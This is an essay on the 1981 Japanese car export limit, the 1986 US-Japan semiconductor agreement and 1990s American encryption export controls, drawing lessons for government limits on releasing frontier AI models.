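Economists agree that the limit raised car prices but disagree about when. Crandall used Japanese wages, interest rates, steel prices and the value of the yen to explain the prices of Japanese cars in America from 1976 to 1980, then used the same relationship to estimate later prices without a limit. By 1984 the average car cost about $2,400 more than the estimate. As a check, Crandall compared the American and Japanese prices of two popular small Japanese cars. They cost about $500 more in America than in Japan in 1980, and over $3,200 more in 1985.

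Berry and colleagues built a more detailed model from 2,217 observations of car models sold between 1971 and 1990. They estimated how buyers weigh price against size, power and fuel costs, and how much each car cost to make. For each year, they then calculated the tax on each imported Japanese car that would have led to the prices buyers paid. A tax of zero meant that the limit had no effect on prices that year.

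| Year starting in April | Ceiling on cars | Imports above or below the full allowance | Price above Crandall's estimate | Tax equivalent in Berry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.68 million | +813 | $291 | –$85 |
| 1982 | 1.68 million | –1,302 | $352 | –$22 |
| 1983 | 1.68 million | +19,194 | $1,703 | $1 |
| 1984 | 1.85 million | +15,250 | $2,391 | $403 |
| 1985 | 2.3 million | +99,407 | – | $361 |
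| 1986 | 2.3 million | +12,707 | – | $675 |
| 1987 | 2.3 million | –128,617 | – | $1,558 |
| 1988 | 2.3 million | –390,696 | – | $1,490 |
| 1989 | 2.3 million | –490,080 | – | $1,277 |
| 1990 | 2.3 million | –594,172 | – | $1,063 |

Berry and colleagues found that the limits had almost no effect on prices in the first three years, and none they could clearly distinguish from zero until 1986. The largest effects they found came after 1986, when imports had fallen below the ceiling. This is odd, because a limit that companies don't reach should not raise prices. A few popular makers may have used up their own allocations while others fell short, but by 1990 almost a quarter of the total allowance was going unused.

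The exchange rate probably explains much of the disagreement. The dollar rose strongly until 1985, which should have made Japanese cars cheaper in America, but it didn't, and Crandall attributes the difference to the limit. The yen then rose just as strongly, which should have raised prices. But exchange rates have almost no effect on costs in the model by Berry and colleagues, so the yen may have caused some of the price increase they attribute to the limit.

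*Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s* (Aizcorbe, 2007) supports Crandall's timing. If a limit is holding back sales, scarcity determines the price of a Japanese car, and a change in the yen should have little effect on it. After 1986, a stronger yen did raise car prices, including those of American cars, so Aizcorbe concludes that the limit was no longer holding back sales. The results for earlier years are inconclusive but consistent with a limit that was still holding them back. Together with the import figures, this suggests that the limit mattered most from about 1983 to 1986, including a period when the American government was no longer asking for it.

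American carmakers raised their prices too, as Krishna's model predicts. Crandall estimated that their cars cost $750 to $1,000 more in 1984 and 1985 because of the limit. Prices would have risen much less in a competitive industry, but three companies dominated American production, and the limit seems to have helped them hold back output together. According to Cohen, the companies chose higher profits over winning back customers with lower prices.

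### Who collected the gain

When a government restricts imports with a tariff, it collects the difference between the world price and the higher domestic price, but under an export limit the exporters keep that money. Cohen reports Crandall's estimate that the limit added as much as $3 billion to Japanese carmakers' profits in 1984. Toyota, Nissan and Honda spent much of their extra profit on research, new models and more flexible factories, so American buyers paid for improvements at U.S. carmakers' strongest competitors.

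European carmakers also gained, although they had not agreed to limit their exports. Atsumi summarizes a 1988 study by Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin, which found that European companies raised their American prices once Japan limited its exports. The study estimated that these higher European prices cost the United States $1.5 billion in 1982 and $3.4 billion in 1984. The corresponding American losses to Japan were $2.3 billion and $2.4 billion, so by 1984 European carmakers were gaining more from American buyers than Japanese carmakers were. The study also estimated that in 1982 the limit cost the United States about $180,000 for each job it saved.

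Berry and colleagues estimated that the limits raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion and left consumers about $13 billion worse off. The net loss of $3 billion has a standard error of $7.5 billion, so they could not rule out a gain for the country. They also estimated that a tariff would have left the United States about $8.3 billion better off than the limits did, because the government would have collected the revenue. That estimate is just as uncertain.

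In early 1985, Ford, Chrysler and the union wanted Japan to keep the limit, while General Motors wanted it to end, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Costly Truth About Auto Import Quotas*. By then General Motors was building cars in the United States with Toyota, and a partnership with a restrained company can quickly change a firm's view of the restraint.

### How the limit lost its force

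The limit applied to the number of cars, not their value, so Japanese companies shipped more expensive ones. If scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of every car, a $5,000 model becomes 20 percent more expensive and a $10,000 model only 10 percent. The more expensive model then looks like a better deal compared with the cheaper one, and the seller earns more from each car it is allowed to export. Atsumi reports that the economist Robert Feenstra studied Japanese exports from 1979 to 1985 and confirmed that they shifted toward larger and more powerful cars after the limit began. Companies also made sunroofs and power steering standard instead of optional.

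A briefing paper in the Treasury Department's files had warned that a limit on the number of imported cars could give foreign competitors "a license" to take over the most profitable part of the American market. Japanese companies did move into midsize and then luxury cars, while Korean and smaller Japanese producers took over much of the market for cheap cars.

Japanese companies weakened the limit further by building cars in the United States. These cars did not count toward it, as American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* explains. Honda began American production in 1982, and almost every other Japanese carmaker had followed by the end of the decade. Their American output rose from 1,500 cars in 1982 to about 254,000 in 1985, 1.13 million in 1989 and 1.54 million in 1993, when it exceeded their exports from Japan for the first time.

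American Compass, a think tank that favors trade protection, credits the limit with attracting more than $25 billion in foreign investment and creating over 100,000 jobs within a decade. Some of that would have happened anyway. Honda set up its American manufacturing company in 1978 and Nissan did the same in July 1980, both before Reagan was elected. The rise of the yen after 1985 also made it cheaper to build cars in America than to ship them there. But the limit still gave companies a strong reason to build quickly, because they feared it would be lowered and American factories would protect them if it was.

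Japanese carmakers did not need to break the limit to get around it. In the first six years, imports never exceeded the full allowance by more than about 4 percent, and part of that excess may only reflect cars that left Japan in one year and arrived in the next. From 1987, the companies no longer needed their whole allowance, so they had little to gain by cheating. When the limit ended in 1994, a new world trade agreement was about to ban such arrangements, but the limit was already having little effect.

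### Scarce cars and scarce AI models

A lab that limits a release can profit from the scarcity by charging the chosen customers more, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos Preview. If the lab doesn't raise its price, those customers benefit instead, because they have a tool that their competitors can't buy. Early access is then worth money, and since the summer the government has helped decide who gets it. The Japanese ministry had similar power over its carmakers, but it allocated sales by past market share. The White House has published no comparable rule for choosing a model's first customers.

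Limits on model releases are less likely than the car limit to raise prices across the market. In June, Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5, but it could sell as much access to Claude Opus 4.8 as its computers could handle. OpenAI therefore still faced a competitor that could take on more customers, except in work that required the newest models. Even there, OpenAI seems to have used Anthropic's absence to sign up partners, not to charge more. Chinese open-weight models also kept prices down, and their supply can grow far faster than the supply of European cars could in the 1980s.

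Unlike the car limit, which restricted quantity but left companies free to improve their products, a release limit holds back improved products without restricting sales of existing ones. This could make competition tougher, because if each lab has to keep its best model off the market, the models still on sale may be more alike, and customers can more easily choose the cheapest.

Delaying only one lab's model also shortens that lab's time in the lead, a loss the quota didn't impose on Toyota. Suppose a new model would normally lead the market for six months before a rival caught up. If the government holds back only that model for two months, the lab loses a third of its time in the lead. But if the government delays every lab equally, the labs keep their relative positions, and each has longer to earn money from its existing model before paying to train the next. A joint slowdown could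 therefore be profitable even without higher prices, as long as outsiders don't catch up in the meantime.

A shared cap on computing power would be closer to the car limit, because it would restrict how much each lab could sell. A lab with no spare capacity couldn't serve customers who left a more expensive rival, so both labs would have reason to raise their prices. Because higher prices would benefit labs at their customers' expense, labs might accept a cap more readily than a delay, and customers should be more suspicious of it.

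Labs could also respond to some rules by upgrading, as Japanese carmakers did. Amodei's proposed law would impose the same waiting period however much better a new model was, so a lab would have a reason to train fewer models and make each one a bigger advance. Bigger advances are harder to test safely because researchers learn less from the previous model about what the next one might do. Tying the length of the wait to the size of the improvement would reduce this problem, but regulators would then have to measure capability.

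Using a withheld model inside the company is the closest equivalent to building a factory in the United States. A release limit restricts how many customers get access, just as the car limit restricted how many vehicles crossed the border. A lab could fully comply while keeping the model to itself and selling what it produces, for instance by searching a customer's software for flaws, or while using it to develop the next model. When Honda and Toyota built cars in America, they hired American workers, as the union had wanted from the start. But a lab that moves its most powerful model from public release to internal research gets around the limit without serving its purpose, and if the danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development, doing so makes the danger worse.

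## The US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986

In 1986, Japan's trade ministry promised the United States that Japanese companies would stop selling memory chips too cheaply. Carmakers had kept to the export limit the ministry set five years earlier, but many chip sellers ignored the ministry until the American government put tariffs on other Japanese goods.

### The collapse in memory prices

The dispute centered on DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), the chips that hold a computer's data while it runs. One company's DRAM could usually replace another's, so producers competed mainly on price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that American companies' share of world DRAM sales fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent.

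Computer sales then slumped. The price of a 256K DRAM chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. Chipmakers had already paid for their research and factories, and each extra chip cost little to make, so they kept producing and cut their prices. American memory producers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Every American company that sold DRAMs to others left the market except Texas Instruments and Micron.

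American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in trade law means exporting goods below their "fair value". Officials often had to work out that value from estimates of a company's costs. According to *Flawed policy*, Hart's review of a 1996 book by Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the Brookings Institution, Flamm later argued that the low prices were a normal result of chipmakers' costs falling as they gain experience. Suppose a company makes one million chips in its first year at a cost of $5 each and four million in its second year at a cost of $2 each. If it charges $3 throughout, it loses $2 million in the first year but earns a profit of $4 million in the second. A dumping investigation in the first year would still find that it was selling below cost.

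Irwin was skeptical too, noting that Japan's share of American purchases of 64K DRAMs had fallen from 29 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. But the dumping cases followed a legal timetable. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary duties of 20 to 109 percent on newer DRAMs, which would become final that summer unless the two governments reached a deal. This made the threat to Japan more certain than the 1981 car bill, which the president could have vetoed.

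### What Japan promised

The negotiators finished shortly before midnight on July 30, 1986. Their five-year agreement had three main parts:

- **The American market.** The Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan promised to take "appropriate actions" against exports below a company's fair value.
- **Other countries.** Japan would "monitor, as appropriate" the costs and prices of chips it exported elsewhere. The text did not say what it had to do if it found dumping.
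- **The Japanese market.** In a secret side letter, Japan recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' share of Japanese chip sales would grow to slightly above 20 percent in five years. Their share was then 8.5 percent.

Japan had earlier offered a price floor that applied only in the United States. American chipmakers rejected it because Japanese companies could still have sold cheap chips in Europe and Asia and taken the Americans' customers there. Foreign computer makers would also have paid less for memory than American ones.

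The agreement's vague wording made it easier to sign but harder to enforce. The American government believed Japan had promised to stop dumping everywhere and to deliver the 20 percent share. Japan denied making either promise, and the Americans could not publish the side letter to support their reading. The AI labs' September pledges have a similar weakness.

### Cheap chips and the 1987 tariffs

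The Japanese ministry tried to raise prices by limiting supply. It published forecasts of supply and demand that served as production targets. It had no legal power to make companies cut output, but a company that ignored the targets might wait longer for its export licenses.

At first the ministry's guidelines were easy to evade. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative, although its parent was one of the two American companies that stood to gain most from higher DRAM prices. Chips also reached the United States through other countries. According to stories Irwin repeats, dealers bought them cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border. A car trunk supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price gap would have brought in $50,000 per trip.

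In January 1987 the Reagan administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. In February the ministry told companies to cut output by 10 percent. The American chipmakers' association then accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages, even though the association had demanded higher prices. Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce official who had championed the chipmakers, later wrote that the United States had in effect asked Japan for "a government-led cartel".

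In March the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong. American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. On April 17 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration said $135 million of that was for continued dumping in other countries and $165 million was for the lack of progress in the Japanese market. It chose goods made by the big Japanese chipmakers, mostly ones that Americans could buy from other suppliers, so it could punish the companies without making chips more expensive.

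Japanese companies then followed the ministry's instructions more closely. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, described four controls on exports:

1. Exporters needed a license, which in practice meant government approval of the price.
2. Foreign buyers had to register with the ministry.
3. Every shipment needed a certificate from the company that had made the chips.
4. The ministry issued informal guidelines on how much to sell in each region.

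Registration and certificates made it harder for foreigners to buy through unofficial dealers in Japan. The United States lifted $51 million of the tariffs in June. In November it found that Japan was complying fully on dumping and lifted the remaining $84 million of the dumping-related tariffs. Some ministry officials were reportedly pleased about the tariffs, because they proved to the companies that they should have listened to the ministry.

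The order of events suggests that compliance depended on the government actually imposing a penalty. The threat alone had not been enough, perhaps because companies doubted that Reagan would punish an ally over chips. But the tariffs were probably only part of the reason, because demand for computers was also recovering in 1987, and companies have less reason to sell cheaply when buyers are short of chips.

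The other half of the penalty, $165 million in tariffs over access to the Japanese market, worked far more slowly. The tariffs stayed in force until 1991, but foreign companies' market share rose only from 9 percent in early 1987 to 13.4 percent in early 1991, and did not pass 20 percent until the end of 1992. The ministry could delay a company's exports, but it had less power over what Japanese companies bought. Higher export prices also raised chipmakers' profits, while Japanese customers got no similar benefit from buying more American chips. AI labs that lose money by withholding models more closely resemble those customers, so a single round of penalties might not change their behavior for long.

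Japan's trade ministry had promised that its companies would comply before it had the power to make them. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each government would be making the same kind of promise about its own labs. An inspector who found a violation might not know whether the other government had broken its promise or had failed to make its labs comply.

Informal government requests can also expose companies to antitrust investigations. In 1982 the Commerce Department warned the ministry that it was inclined to monitor Japanese chip prices, and Japanese companies reduced their exports. Within months the Justice Department was investigating them for colluding to raise American prices. Nothing came of the investigation, but AI labs that slow down together at the request of one part of the government could face the same problem.

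### The shortage of 1988

Memory prices had fallen steeply for 20 years. According to Flamm, they rose substantially in 1987 and 1988 and stayed up for the first time in the industry's recorded history. The price of a 256K DRAM went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later.

Buyers without long-term contracts suffered most. Flamm collected weekly prices from one of the largest American retailers of memory chips and found that they quadrupled between early 1987 and early 1988. Contract prices rose by only 60 percent. Perhaps 70 percent of DRAMs were sold under contracts between producers and large users, so the retail figures overstate the shortage for the market as a whole.

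Flamm and Irwin disagree about how much the agreement contributed to the price rise. Irwin thinks the rise mainly reflected surging demand from computer makers and that the ministry's production cuts made it worse. Flamm suspected in 1993 that the agreement "may have catalyzed" the reversal. According to Hart's summary, Flamm argued in the later book that the agreement had created a Japanese cartel, which the ministry guided at first and the companies then continued privately.

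Prices of EPROMs, another type of memory chip, support Flamm's emphasis on control over supply. The American price floors covered EPROMs too, but their prices did not jump in 1988. American companies had never stopped making them, so Japanese producers had much less power over that market than over the DRAM market, where they made 80 to 90 percent of world sales. From 1989, when the ministry was intervening less, DRAM prices in the United States stayed well above the estimated floors, so the floors can't have been holding them up. Strong demand or quiet cooperation between the companies could have kept prices high.

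Irwin accepts some of this evidence and borrows Krishna's term "facilitating practice" to describe how the controls may have helped Japanese exporters collude. The two explanations also overlap. Companies that had cut production had invested less in new capacity, so they could not increase output quickly when demand returned. A surge in demand that might have caused only a brief shortage therefore raised prices for longer.

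The yen's rise against the dollar complicates both accounts. The dollar averaged 167 yen in 1986 and 130 in 1988, according to Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989). A chip with a constant yen price would have become 28 percent more expensive in dollars, about half the increase in the price of a 256K DRAM.

### Who paid for the higher prices

According to market analysts, Japanese producers earned about $1.2 billion in 1988 from just the 1M DRAM, the generation after the 256K. As with cars, the restrained companies could spend the extra profit on research and better products. Among American producers, Texas Instruments made as much as 60 percent of its 1988 profits from DRAMs, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But the American companies that had abandoned DRAMs did not start making them again. Several of them backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories, which collapsed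 in January 1990 because too few companies would invest or promise to buy its chips.

Irwin cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million, and consumers lost $1.2 billion. If all those consumers were American, the United States was $940 million worse off. Flamm took the harsher view that the costs to equipment makers and their customers were much larger than the Japanese producers' gains.

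American computer makers paid more for memory than their Japanese competitors because the agreement's price floor did not apply in Japan. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the agreement harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The government had protected one strategic industry at the expense of another. A limit on AI models could likewise put American companies at a disadvantage if it kept a powerful tool from them while their foreign rivals could still use something similar.

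Computer makers did little to resist the agreement beforehand. Their trade association supported the original complaint about the Japanese market because its members did not expect the outcome to affect chip prices. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard formed a separate lobby. By October 1990 it had persuaded the chipmakers to give up the price floors in exchange for its support on market access, and the governments left the floors out of the 1991 agreement. AI customers acted much faster, suing the labs within a week of the September pledges.

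### The European complaint

In October 1986, the European Community objected that Japan and the United States were raising chip prices for European buyers. It also suspected that the side letter gave American companies privileged access to Japan, and it complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules at the time. On April 15, 1987, two days before the American tariffs took effect, the GATT Council agreed to set up a panel (Raghavan, 1987, *GATT Panel to Look into U.S.-Japan Chips Agreement*).

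In 1988 the panel ruled that Japan's controls on sales to third countries broke the GATT's rules against restricting exports. It did not find that the market-share provisions discriminated against Europe. Japan's ambassador disputed the panel's view that government forecasts of supply and demand amounted to export restrictions, but promised to bring the controls into compliance, according to SUNS (1988), a trade news bulletin. The panel based its ruling on how the system worked, even though much of it consisted of informal guidance. By the same reasoning, a government request to an AI lab could still be a restriction even if it is called voluntary.

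In March 1989, Japan announced that it would collect export prices only after chips had been shipped (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*), so it could no longer stop a cheap sale in advance. Later that year, the European Community made its own agreement with Japan that set minimum prices for chips sold in Europe, so European buyers did not get cheap chips for long. Countries that object to a restraint organized by others may still want one that protects their own producers.

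### How Samsung gained

The agreement did not limit South Korean companies, which could sell as many chips as they could make at the higher prices. Samsung was well placed to benefit because, according to Samsung (2012), it developed a 1M DRAM in 1986 and began mass production in 1987.

| Year | Samsung's share of the world memory chip market |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Almost zero |
| 1986 | 1.4% |
| 1988 | 5.6% |
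| 1993 | 10.2% |

Samsung overtook Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer in the early 1990s. By 1996 Korean companies held about 40 percent of the DRAM market, as much as Japanese companies did.

The agreement can't explain why Korean companies entered the memory chip market, because they had begun their push in 1983, and Samsung had developed its 1M chip before prices rose. They also had other sources of money. Samsung belonged to a group with $50 billion in sales, and the Korean government paid more than half of a $360 million program of joint chip research between 1986 and 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*.

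Irwin says only that higher prices "accelerated" Korean entry, which seems about right. Samsung gained 4.2 percentage points of the memory market in the two years when prices were rising and 4.6 in the next five. Even if the agreement had caused all of the first gain, it would directly account for less than half of Samsung's share in 1993. The agreement's indirect effect could be larger, because profits from the late 1980s helped pay for later factories. But Samsung kept investing heavily long after the shortage. In 1992 it planned to spend $1.3 billion on chip production, almost as much as its chip sales the year before.

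Micron turned against the Korean companies in 1992 and accused them of dumping. South Korea offered the United States an agreement like Japan's, in which its industry would monitor export prices and its government would help American companies sell more chips in Korea. Micron opposed the deal because it expected protection from high duties, and the Commerce Department let the offer drop. The preliminary duty on Samsung had been 87 percent, but the final duty was 0.74 percent. The United States had missed a chance to include the main outsider in the restraint, and by then Samsung was strong enough to compete without the high prices that had helped it grow.

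Chinese AI labs could gain from an American slowdown faster than Samsung gained from the 1986 agreement, because Samsung had to build factories and win over cautious customers. One industry source told Flamm that just testing and approving a second supplier for a chip already in use cost $120,000, whereas many AI customers can switch models almost immediately.

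## American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike memory chips, this software could be made without a factory. American software companies lost sales under the restrictions and spent much of the decade trying to end them, whereas the Japanese carmakers had come to accept a limit that raised their profits.

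### What American companies could sell abroad

American law treated encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department license that named the product and the actual customer, as Diffie and Landau explained in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Approval took weeks or months, and companies that sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a license even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

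In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month, and faster machines could soon do it in far less time.

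The compromise can't have pleased either side, because 40-bit keys were too short to protect a company's product plans, but even weak encryption would hamper spy agencies if enough people used it. The agencies' equipment had only a fraction of a second to check whether a message was worth recording.

The rules covered only exports, but they also weakened the encryption Americans used at home. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a program cost more than making one, and a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Companies therefore often sold the weak version everywhere. Similarly, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for Americans in June 2026 because it could not reliably tell them apart from foreigners.

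### Bargains with individual companies

The Clinton administration was willing to allow stronger encryption if the authorities could still read the messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of a key that could decrypt them. Only two of the 320 public comments were positive, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, and few customers bought the chip.

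Officials had more success when they bargained over exports. In January 1996 IBM won permission to export a version of Lotus Notes with 64-bit encryption keys by giving the government 24 bits of each key, as the Wall Street Journal reported in *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). The government then had to guess only the other 40 bits. A machine that could try every 40-bit combination in an hour would have needed about 1,900 years to try every 64-bit key. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough" to negotiate a short-term solution.

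That October, Vice President Al Gore made every company a similar offer. For two years they could export products with 56-bit keys, which are about 65,000 times harder to crack than 40-bit ones, if they promised to develop "key recovery". This technology keeps a spare key for an employer to use if an employee dies, or for the police to use with a court order. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, permission lasted six months at a time, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. The government could therefore impose the penalty at each renewal, and recurring penalties of this kind work best in the repeated game.

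Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, immediately formed a Key Recovery Alliance. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said in Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) that "export controls are a fact of life." The alliance eventually had more than 50 members.

The offer gave each company a reason to accept before its rivals did. A company that accepted could sell 56-bit products abroad while its competitors were limited to 40 bits, though the industry might have won better terms if every company had refused. By June 1997, more than 12 companies had permission and another 12 had applied, according to Washington Technology (1997). Netscape, which made a popular web browser, promised to develop key recovery. Trusted Information Systems already had a product that met the government's demands, so it stood to gain if others had to follow.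 Microsoft planned to ask for the same export rights without guaranteeing all the features the government wanted.

These differences didn't stop the companies from lobbying together. Executives from Netscape and Microsoft both pushed for bills that would have sharply reduced the president's power to restrict encryption exports. Bidzos, whose company had helped found the alliance, also asked his customers' lobbyists to fight the rules. Gore's offer had split the industry over what to build but not over what it wanted from Congress, because companies got their export rights by making a promise about future products, without giving political support in return.

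Politicians nevertheless cited the alliance as evidence that the industry backed the policy, according to *NAI Back in Key Recovery Group* (1998). Network Associates, a security software company, complained in December 1997 that the alliance had created a misunderstanding about the company's position, but it had rejoined the group by November 1998.

The alliance also took precautions against antitrust suits by registering in October 1997 under the federal law that can limit damages against joint research ventures. A later filing added 20 members, some of them Canadian, Irish, British or Japanese, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1998).

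In September 1998, before the two years were up, Gore dropped the demand for key recovery plans from companies exporting 56-bit products. Companies that had held out could now export the same products without promising anything. If AI labs expect the government to drop its demands in the same way, they will have a reason to stall instead of making burdensome promises.

### Counting foreign products

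Export law normally let companies argue that a control was pointless because foreign buyers could get comparable goods elsewhere. In November 1996, President Clinton exempted encryption from this "foreign availability" test. He argued that exporting American encryption could do harm even if similar foreign products existed, and that the government could not debate the facts in public without revealing secrets.

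Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, helped pay for a survey of encryption products made outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers spent three weeks updating a December 1997 survey, which had found 656 products in 29 countries. They asked for information on internet mailing lists and looked through trade magazines, but found most of the new products by searching the web.

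The total shows that many foreign suppliers existed, but it does not measure their sales, and it counts a free program the same as a market-leading product. The researchers could confirm that 167 of the products, about a fifth, used one of five ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Their laboratory had obtained some foreign products over the years, but they described no systematic test. They also did not estimate how many sales American companies had lost. Some of the apparent growth may only reflect a more thorough search.

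The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, disputed the industry's claims in *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. It maintained that American encryption was better on the whole and that American companies' dominance was not seriously threatened. But it conceded that few customers checked a product's quality before buying and that most chose by price, features and advertised strength. This weakened its argument, since a foreign product labeled "128-bit" could win customers from an American one labeled "40-bit" whether or not it was better made.

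Foreign companies used the American export limits in their marketing. JCP, a British firm, told customers that amateurs had broken American export-strength encryption in 56 hours. Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised long keys and "no backdoors", which suggests that the American government's campaign for key recovery had become a selling point for foreign products.

In fiscal 1998 the bureau approved 1,575 of 1,753 license applications and denied only 13. But companies had little reason to apply for licenses they didn't expect to get, and the figures leave out customers who bought elsewhere because they would not wait.

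The best evidence of lost business concerns one German company, Brokat. Founded in 1994, it sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, according to an advisory committee report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but it helped the company sell the rest of its banking software. Netscape and Microsoft may not have lost any browser users to Brokat, so a study of browser or encryption sales alone would have missed most of the damage. A foreign AI company could likewise win customers for a much larger product by offering one ability that American labs withhold.

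Some American companies responded by moving the work abroad. RSA and Sun Microsystems acquired foreign expertise and kept it overseas so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Honda had built factories in the United States to get around a trade limit, but software companies could get around the export rules without building factories. The government tried to prevent this by requiring Americans to get a license before helping foreigners develop encryption.

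### Software that nobody could recall

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. Its keys were much longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread around the world. The Customs Service opened an investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. A conviction would not have removed the program from foreign computers, and a government today would likewise be unable to recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

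The government also could not easily stop people from publishing source code, the text that programmers write. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge it. But officials refused to let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a disk containing code from a cryptography textbook, even though foreign readers could legally buy the book and type in the code. The textbook had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas.

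Yet PGP damaged the policy much less than its availability might suggest. Several of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees remembered it as too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them the agency worried far more about big companies. He said it would gladly have accepted a guarantee that no company earning over $10 million a year would write encryption software, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

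### The attempt to bring in other countries

The United States would gain more from its export controls if other countries that produced encryption adopted them too. It first sought support for key recovery, but in 1997 the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it outright.

The US government then turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and technology with military uses. Its rules had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members agreed to control such software if its keys were longer than 64 bits and to stop controlling all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

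The American envoy, David Aaron, said the deal went "a long way toward leveling the playing field for exporters", according to USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998). The German government said nearly the opposite, stressing that members had relaxed the controls, required no key recovery and banned no exports, as reported in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998).

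Both governments could claim success because the members had agreed only on a list of products to control. Each country still decided which licenses to grant, so a government could keep to the agreement and approve every application. No one could punish it, and a country with a company like Brokat had an obvious reason to grant licenses freely. The new members could therefore go on acting much like countries outside the agreement.

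The agreement also depended on trust in the country that had organized it. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. Governments that might have followed the American lead on encryption now wanted strong encryption to protect themselves from American spying. China could react the same way to an American proposal for inspecting AI labs if it suspected the inspectors of collecting commercial or military secrets.

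### Why the controls ended

On September 16, 1999, Gore announced that the government would largely give up limits on key length. Under rules published on January 14, 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review. Officials kept more control over sales to foreign governments and over products for large communications networks. The joint approach announced in Vienna lasted about 18 months. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States, and Washington matched the change in July.

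Foreign competition alone can't explain the timing. A software trade group had already found 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, and the controls lasted more than six years after that. Hoffman and colleagues published their count three months before Gore's announcement, and their institute's page on the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes it as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. But Congress had been considering bills to loosen the controls since 1996, so the count probably helped a campaign that was already close to winning.

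The growth of online commerce fits the timing better. Encryption had been a specialist product, but banks, shops and their customers now needed it for ordinary transactions. The controls therefore put more American sales at risk each year and gave the companies more allies.

Industry lobbying turned that demand into political pressure. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and concluded that key recovery failed because of one argument, that foreigners would not buy American products that the American government could read. Baker recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at whether this was true. Jarvis and Martin's conclusion is more about key recovery than the export limits, but the companies made much the same argument against both. By 1999 a bill to free exports had passed five House committees. The administration loosened the rules itself before the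 full House could vote, which left it free to tighten them again later. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

The importance of the court cases is harder to judge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, persuaded a federal judge in California that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed. Karn lost a similar case in Washington. Richard George, a former NSA official, told Jarvis and Martin that the rulings were the main reason the government gave up on key recovery. Bruce McConnell, who had helped lead White House work on encryption, could not remember any policy briefing that mentioned them. But the government's lawyers evidently took the risk of defeat seriously, since the government used the new rules to have Bernstein's case declared moot before a larger panel of judges could hear it.

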